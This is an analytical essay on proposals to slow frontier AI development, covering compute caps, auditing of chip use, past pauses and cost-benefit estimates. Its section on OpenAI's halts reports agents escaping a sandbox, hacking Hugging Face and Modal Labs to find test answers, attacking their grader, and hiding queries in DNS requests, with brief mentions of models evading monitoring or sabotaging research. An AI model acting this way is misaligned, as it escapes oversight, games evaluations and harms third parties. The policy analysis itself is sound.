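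These objections are serious, but the first would matter less if further progress required better base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover doubt that it does in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build a smarter system despite the limit.

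They still support the proposal, since companies could start with a flawed standard and improve it. They think a shared test set would be easy to arrange and that a numerical score would be harder to manipulate than a safety case. But auditors would have to read the training code and data to see whether a company had distorted its score, and Pachocki doesn't say who would make that judgment. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

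### Speed limits on AI that builds AI

A regulator could cap how much a model's capability score may rise in a year, but companies would then have a strong reason to make their models look weaker in tests. Lifland and colleagues' remaining option, which restricts something easier to observe, would make companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. They could sell the model to customers in the meantime.

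The delay slows recursive self-improvement because each generation of AI has to wait before helping build the next. It also gives people nine months to study a model before it has a chance to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh.

The difference between two weeks and nine months is large if AI labour is improving quickly. Suppose that nearly all of the tenfold gain in research labour that Cotra estimates for Anthropic came at a steady rate over the past year. A company delayed by d days would then have 10^(−d/365) times the labour it would otherwise have. Raising this to the power of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, gives the effect on the search for better methods.

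| Delay | Labour compared with no delay | Reduction in the pace of new methods |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% | 5% |
| 60 days | 68% | 19% |
| 90 days | 57% | 27% |
| Nine months | 18% | 61% |

If labour had grown only threefold over the year, the nine-month delay would slow the search for methods by 36%. On either assumption, Anthropic's two weeks hardly affect speed, but they give evaluators some time to examine the model.

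A company could offset part of the delay by running more copies of an older model, which is one reason to pair the delay with a limit on research compute. But Lifland and colleagues advise against combining the delay with the 70% and 25% minimums, and would pick one or the other. The law would also have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which often looks much the same. Auditors would need to see what employees used a new model for, and a company that wanted to evade the rule would try to pass off AI research as ordinary programming.

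Leicht sees a speed limit as a practical way to ban the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement without defining it. A company whose models improved too fast would be breaking the law, whatever the cause. This works only if someone measures the models' progress often enough. Leicht doubts that quarterly reports would be frequent enough in 2027, because too much could happen between them.

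### Checking what companies do with their chips

Larsen and Dean point out that any measure that slows AI has to reduce an input or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. A company could evade either kind of measure by secretly running some chips outside the rules, so most schemes depend on reliable records of what the chips are doing.

Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, including who started it, what type of chip it used, how long it took, and what code and data it involved. Since a newer chip does more work per hour, the company would convert all chip time into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals with an estimate of the error, and an independent auditor would check them.

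The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classed as harmless, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that class really went to capabilities research, the chance of picking at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only a hundredth did, the chance would fall to 26% for one report, but a few such projects would almost certainly appear over a year of reports. Readers would still have to recognise them from the company's own descriptions.

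Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version is robust enough against a company that is trying to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay around 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company limited to 20% might be using 26%, which would speed up its search for methods by about an eighth under Greenblatt's formula. The limit would still remove most of the research compute. Larsen and Dean also want false reports to have legal consequences, for example by making the figures part of a company's financial disclosures.

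Auditors can check more if they work inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher cites this as a model for AI companies. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how the company divides its compute.

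Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to protect information that could help other developers. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Under a legal limit, evaluators would also need the right to show everything to a regulator. Otherwise the company could hide a violation by calling the evidence a trade secret.

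Records and resident auditors may not be enough between countries that don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that show whether a chip is training a new model or running an approved one. If these devices worked, countries could permit more uses with fewer inspections. But the devices are at an early stage, and they reveal nothing about chips whose location is unknown.

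### Research that needs few chips

Chip monitoring works much less well for research. Scher reports that a colleague, Peter Barnett, analyzed Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new methods in those models. That is half the number of chips the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

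The other half needed more, and many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. A secret group could therefore find promising ideas without detection, but would find it harder to learn which of them improve a frontier model. Inspectors could also suspect a developer of using forbidden research if its model became more capable without an approved reason.

For the early stages, governments would have to watch people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, which is few enough for interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Of the 28 measures Scher lists for checking or supporting a research ban, rewards for whistleblowers have one of the better records in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

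Surprise inspections are less proven. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no state ever has. Governments could be just as reluctant to accuse one another over AI. AI systems could scan the code of companies that declared their work, looking for forbidden experiments and reporting only suspicious results to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the companies gave the scanner all their code and that nobody had tricked it.

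All of this becomes harder as AI takes over research. A person who knows about a secret project may quit and report it, but a company or government can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips can run, and small models run on home hardware. At declared sites, inspectors could at least monitor AI systems more closely than employees, with fewer legal and moral objections. Scher also suggests preventing the development and spread of models that can do AI research. Anthropic was already using such models in 2026, so for those models only the spread could still be prevented.

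## What deliberate slowdowns have achieved so far

Calls to slow AI have been far more common than actual slowdowns. By December 2026, tens of thousands of people had signed letters, Anthropic had adopted a plan, and the US government had kept two finished models off the market for almost three weeks. The clearest cases of a company halting frontier training are two stops at OpenAI, each after its own AI agents escaped.

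### The letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would then enforce.

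The open letter's demand was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when it became public. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put the total at over 50,000 within two months. The institute's page lists 31,810, perhaps because it removed names it couldn't verify.

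Struckman and Kupiec, then at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had seriously expected a six-month pause, and some didn't think it was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed.

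They hoped the letter would draw attention, make developers more cautious, push regulators to act and alert the public. Most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter, and many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being careful. He believed companies had slowed down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know.

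According to Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, the companies hardly responded at first, but critics responded more quickly. Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it, and they would be stopping a technology they didn't understand. The investor Daniel Petre saw no chance that China would stop too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a pause would do nothing about the harm AI was already causing.

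No leading company announced a pause. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could therefore have met the letter's central demand for a while without changing its plans. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it announced that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. So during the months of the proposed pause, Google was training the kind of system the letter was meant to stop. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

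Governments became more active. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The letter may have helped bring about that order, but reporting a training run does not delay it.

### Two finished models withdrawn

The US government later held back frontier models, though not in the way the letter's signatories wanted. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access 19 days later, on 1 July. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's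 models.

Both measures applied to models that the companies had already trained. Customers had to wait, but researchers could keep building the next generation. A withdrawal may help research for a short time, because chips that were serving customers can be used for experiments. Larsen and Dean propose the opposite shift. Frequent or long withdrawals would eventually reduce the revenue available for research, but 19 days is too short to matter much.

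Companies had delayed releases before without being ordered to. In 2019, OpenAI waited almost nine months to publish the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to generate misleading text. It also spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after training it and before releasing it. These delays gave the company and outside testers time to look for problems, but they didn't stop OpenAI from working on better models.

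### OpenAI's two halts

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 led to a halt in training. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep models off the internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them out, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems and look for the answers to the test, as Nolan reports.

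Thousands of agents (copies of the models working on their own) escaped the sandbox, and hundreds joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The agents also hacked Modal Labs, another technology company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei adds that the agents tried to break into the software that graded them.

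OpenAI shut down the agents on 20 July and disclosed the attack the next day. It withdrew the prototype from its researchers and encrypted it. In late July, it began a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rebuilding its research and training systems when it announced the stop on 18 August. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The break-in was only one reason for these measures, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Tests had also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability.

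The company used the time to improve its sandboxes and monitoring, but the improvements failed within five weeks of the announcement. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent sent questions to a public chatbot by hiding them in its requests to the resolver. OpenAI conceded that its network controls had a gap.

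This time OpenAI stopped both training and running its most capable models. Not running them matters because it also prevents their use in research, whereas most proposals for a pause would let companies keep using existing models for that purpose. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, so the halt lasted between six and eleven days, depending on how soon after the escape it began.

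By late October, OpenAI had moved frontier training into environments with no internet access and several layers of isolation, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also told its strongest models to try to break out. They found new paths to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs inside them. OpenAI could then fix these weaknesses. Telling the models to break out was a better test than the company seems to have run in August.

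OpenAI ended both halts when it decided its defences were good enough. No outsider had to agree, and none of its competitors had to stop at the same time.

### Asking for a way to slow down

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

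The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a neutral party to check that every company was doing so.

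People who disagreed about what should happen next supported this modest request. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind, according to a rough count in Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

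Few of the people who signed in 2023 could have paused a frontier model. The 2026 signatories included people who run AI companies and their research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped write it. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic had already become the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

Yet the signatories also explained why none of them would act on it alone. Each company is under intense pressure to keep up with the others, so the first to slow down may lose its place. OpenAI's halts show that a company will stop by itself for a few weeks when its own systems are out of control, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for months because of a danger that all companies share.

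### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan to overcome that problem. First, every frontier company would take in resident evaluators to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

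Anthropic has partly carried out that step. On 18 September, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

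METR started work at Anthropic on 12 August, before Amodei published the plan. By the end of October, its staff had held about fifteen interviews to assess Anthropic's progress. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

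Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, arguing that it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. A month later, Anthropic announced wider access for METR, which has since publicly disclosed Anthropic's redactions, so the evaluators have some independence. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR depends on Anthropic's permission, whereas a bank supervisor can rely on the law when a bank refuses to cooperate. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what resident evaluators may see or how they should report it.

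Companies have made less progress on the second step. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump described it as "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

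The accord could become the basis for common safety standards, but it did not limit the speed of progress, the part of the second step that would slow development. Amodei had warned that some agreements of that kind would need government support to be legal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict their output. On the third step, no international agreement to limit frontier training was in force by early December.

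So far, the plan has produced better information about one company. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research, which is closer to an actual delay but hardly slows the search for better methods.

### Two pauses in biology

The Future of Life Institute pointed out in its 2023 letter that society had paused other dangerous technologies, including some biological research. Two such pauses are well documented, and both lasted much longer than OpenAI's.

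In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Some would have made bacteria resistant to new antibiotics or able to produce toxins. Others would have put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that the bacteria would escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, other scientists complied.

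The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. Researchers would do the riskier experiments in more secure laboratories and use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They would still put off the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them within a few years, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared.

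The second pause began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at US government laboratories. The government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a special review for such research.

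Officials used those years to commission a long study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board recommended how to judge future proposals. But the resulting review process was weak. Funding agencies decided which projects to send to it, and they sent only a handful in the years that followed.

Both pauses ended when someone had written rules for resuming the work, not on a date fixed in advance. The DNA researchers wrote theirs within months because they badly wanted to return to their experiments, while government officials had less reason to hurry. The institute's 2023 proposal set a minimum pause of six months and a task to do in that time, but didn't specify how good the safety rules had to be before training could resume.

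Frontier AI would be harder to pause, mainly because more money is at stake and most of it is private. In 1974, a fairly small group of mostly academic laboratories worked on recombinant DNA, and they had no products to sell. Genentech, the first company to turn the technique into a business, was founded in 1976. Scientists who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that waits risks losing customers and investors. The US government could stop gain-of-function projects by withholding grants, but private investors pay for most frontier AI.

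Only a few companies train frontier AI models, probably fewer than the number of laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974, and their data centres are much easier to find than a laboratory bench. That should make an AI pause easier to monitor. But each of those companies employs thousands of people, whereas the biologists of 1974 could settle much of the matter among colleagues who knew each other. Containment was also easier for the biologists, because weakened bacteria don't search for a way out as OpenAI's agents did.

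### How much delay

The table covers the main attempts to slow frontier AI between March 2023 and early December 2026.

| Attempt | What it stopped | For how long | Training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing known | – | – |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Customers' access to two finished models | 19 days | Release |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing, and its signatories did not ask for a delay | – | – |
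| OpenAI's first halt, from late July 2026 | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | 2 weeks | Training |
| OpenAI's second halt, September 2026 | Training and running its most capable models | 6–11 days | Training and internal use |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Nothing so far | – | – |

OpenAI's two halts lasted at most 25 days in total. The hold on its largest planned run may have lasted longer, about nine or ten weeks if it began in late July and ended when training resumed on 1 October. But the hold delayed that run only if OpenAI was otherwise ready to start it, and smaller runs and evaluations continued at least during the summer.

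Even a month's delay at OpenAI would not have delayed the frontier by a month, because Anthropic and Google kept training and the frontier advances whenever any company builds a better model. The known halts to training amount to a few weeks at one company, and nobody has measured any delay in frontier capabilities that can be attributed to deliberate action. Some caution may have gone unrecorded, as Reiner suspected in 2023.

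## What extra time is worth and what it costs

People who want to slow AI by years instead of weeks argue roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI might kill most people or take control away from them for good, and the chance is too large to accept.
2. That chance falls if developers and governments prepare.
3. Preparing takes longer than competing companies are willing to wait.
4. Given more time, they would use it to prepare.

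The conclusion depends on every step. Someone who accepts the first three may still oppose a pause because they expect companies to use it to develop better training methods. Even if the whole argument holds, people will die of diseases that AI might have cured during the delay, income growth will come later, investors will lose money, and a temporary halt might never end.

### Why a pause would have taught less in 2023

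Amodei used to reject the idea that extra time would be useful. Looking back at the 2023 call for a pause, he writes that nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to learn how a dangerous AI might behave to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

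He concludes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, but he doesn't say by how much. In the sequel, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

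OpenAI's two halts in 2026 suggest that a company that stops to fix its security can make real progress in a month or two, even if its first repairs fail. But that progress was in containing models, which is easier to check than progress in giving them the right goals. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a year of alignment research lowers the chance of losing control, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it.

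### One year or many

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that a year or two is far too short and that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems did much of the safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that only an international agreement could provide the time. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

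Amodei's own proposals would not deliver even the one or two years he hopes for. Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project's model predicts for a waiting period before companies may use a new model in AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's commitment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
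| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would cause a much shorter delay of two or three days.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants to stop AI development altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei as proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 km/h after seeing the 14-day commitment. The comparison is persuasive if even a slow driver could not see the edge in time, but Amodei assumes that a slower driver could.

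### Stopping early or stopping late

If safety researchers learn most from the newest models, an early pause wastes time that would be worth more later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds this idea into a mathematical model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can) exists, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their own work, so Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress that soon fades.

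In one version, safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year before AGI exists. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate is 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% when AGI becomes available, waiting 1.3 years cuts it to about 10.5%, and waiting another five years cuts it only to about 8%. Waiting 1.3 years before AGI would have cut it from 20% to 18.7%.

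In this model, a short, late pause is usually best. If AGI is five years away, the best pause lasts about nine months when the risk today is 20% and 1.3 years when it is 50%. When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose the speed of development, the best strategy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying to AGI and then pausing.

The rates are invented, but the idea behind them is plausible and is a stronger form of Amodei's point about 2023. The weak spot in Bostrom's model is the assumption that developers can safely contain a dangerous system while they study it. One of the AI models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype OpenAI had never released. Bostrom finds that the best pause gets shorter if ordinary life becomes more dangerous around the time of AGI. But if the main danger comes from the unreleased system itself, hurrying to build it makes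 little sense.

A pause on new training also leaves researchers with only the models they already have. If Amodei is right that these models are a gold mine, they are enough for a while. The objection gets stronger as the pause goes on and researchers have less left to learn from them.

Bostrom also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, with the launch decision depending on the results. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how such testing changes the wait and the risk in eight scenarios. In one, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. A pause that ends when tests come out well can therefore do better than one with a fixed end date, as long as the people in charge act on the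 results.

### Medicine and share prices

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. However fast AI discovers new treatments, they still have to pass clinical trials and reach patients. That takes time, but starting trials a year later usually means patients get the treatment a year later.

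In May 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey published the most detailed estimate of what a pause would do to financial markets. He assumes a two-year pause from the start of 2028, in which an international agency limits AI development at large data centres. Spending on training falls by 90% and capabilities improve at a fifth of their usual speed. Afterwards, lasting regulation holds progress to half of what it would have been.

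| | Immediate change in value | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −28% | −18% |
| Frontier AI companies | −69% | −64% |
| Chipmakers | −56% | −50% |
| Hyperscalers | −34% | −24% |
| Companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |

Shareholders would lose about $20 trillion at first and still be down about $13 trillion a year later. The S&P 500 immediately falls 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one, so investors in the model react mostly to the pause itself and the slower growth they expect after it, rather than to how long the pause lasts.

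The size of the loss depends on how much investors expect from AI. McCluskey assumes that by 2028 they will expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040. The loss shrinks to 19% if AI is less central to growth and less of its value depends on new training runs, and grows to 36% if the opposite is true. McCluskey warns that some of his assumptions are arbitrary and some will prove wrong.

McCluskey expects borrowers to gain from a pause because AI companies would compete less for capital. He forecasts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation, both well above the 5% of December 2026. He thinks the damage to markets would create moderate political pressure to weaken the pause, while voters worried about their jobs would oppose weakening it.

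### A pause that never ends

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than a decade compared with an unregulated market, with no fixed end date.

Some moratoriums end, as the two pauses in biology did, but others last indefinitely or lead to permanent bans. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958 and later resumed, but a 1963 treaty permanently banned tests above ground. Many countries' moratoriums on human cloning show no sign of ending. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months and then decided to give up nuclear power entirely. Rules can also amount to an undeclared ban. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has been roughly flat since 1990.

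Barnett expects AI to follow the second pattern because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so a law that required proof could block development for decades. Governments would have another reason to extend the pause, because capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended.

He also thinks a long pause would need increasingly harsh enforcement. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade, and better training methods would shorten that time. To keep a pause going for more than a few decades, governments would probably need something like a global police state. Barnett would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence showed that.

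Critics replied that countries would give up on a pause long before they accepted such a state, so calling for a pause barely makes that outcome more likely. They added that most of the benefit would come from shorter pauses. Others said that during a moratorium, experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they learned to build them safely, while strict rules remained for the rest. Barnett did not object to such rules, and was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad.

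Bostrom adds that a pause might drag on even if nobody wants it to be permanent, because the people in charge are rarely very old or very ill. Each year they can wait a little longer, and by the time they can't, others have replaced them. He considers this most likely under a tightly enforced international ban, because no one is still developing AI. It's least likely when the leading company pauses alone, since that pause ends once a competitor catches up.

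The events of 2026 suggest that pauses are more likely to end too soon than to last too long, and no government had imposed one on training by December. Still, Barnett's point about proof applies to anyone who, like Lifland, wants development to stay slow until experts have high confidence in alignment. They would have to say what evidence would be enough, or the pause might never end.

### The break-even point

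A delay is worth it if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by what a catastrophe would destroy, exceeds the benefits people give up by waiting:

Δp × L > B

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people (L), and a successful AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives, or about 60 million a year (B). To break even, a one-year delay then has to cut the risk of catastrophe by 60 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.73 percentage points.

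The true threshold is lower. Someone who dies during the delay loses a long life only if AI would have gone well, so B shrinks as the chance of success falls. With a 20% risk of catastrophe the threshold is about 0.59 points, and with a 50% risk it is about 0.37. The table leaves this correction out.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.73 points |
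| AI prevents half of them | 0.37 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of them | 0.07 points |
| AI gives the dying 10 more years, and a catastrophe costs each person 40 | 0.18 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, but a catastrophe would kill only half of humanity | 1.5 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, and there is a 10% chance that the delay lasts 10 years longer | 1.5 points |

The last row quantifies Barnett's worry. Even at the bottom of his range, the chance that a one-year pause becomes an eleven-year one doubles the pause's expected cost. That chance also adds to the expected benefit if safety research continues during the extra years, but the table doesn't include this.

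A reduction of 0.73 percentage points is harder to achieve when the initial risk is small. If the risk is 20%, a year of preparation has to remove only about 4% of it. If the risk is 10%, the share rises to about 7%, and at 1% it is almost three-quarters, which is a lot to expect from a year of research. Much of the disagreement about pausing is therefore about the level of risk. Someone who puts it at 20% can favour a year's delay even if they expect very little from alignment research.

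A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60–90-day waiting period would delay AI by two to five months, so it would have to cut the risk by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

The threshold also varies by person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so a one-year delay that cuts the risk by 0.07 percentage points is worth it to them. An 80-year-old whose chance is 5% would need a cut of 5 points. Bostrom makes the same argument about poor people, who tend to die sooner and have more to gain from a richer world. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, the best delay is shorter.

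### Why Bostrom's delays are so short

One calculation in Bostrom's paper compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would then lengthen the average life even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The 97% figure is partly why the paper has a reputation for favouring speed, but it's an argument against a permanent ban and has little to do with a delay of a year.

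For delays, Bostrom derives a formula for the best waiting time:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more each year than the yearly death rate, counting only deaths that a successful AI would have prevented.

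Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% per year, or one death per 40 person-years, which is more than three times the actual death rate of 0.73%. Most deaths come in old age, so far fewer people die during a short delay than a constant rate of 2.5% implies. With 0.73%, the same formula gives much longer waits. The third column below comes from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the fourth uses the lower rate.

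| Risk at the start | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay at 2.5% | Best delay at 0.73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The 12- and 20-year figures are too long because people alive today would be older by then and dying at a higher rate. The delays of a few years are closer to the truth than Bostrom's. Judging by these shorter delays, Amodei's year or two seems, if anything, modest for someone who thinks the risk is 20% and that research could halve it every year.

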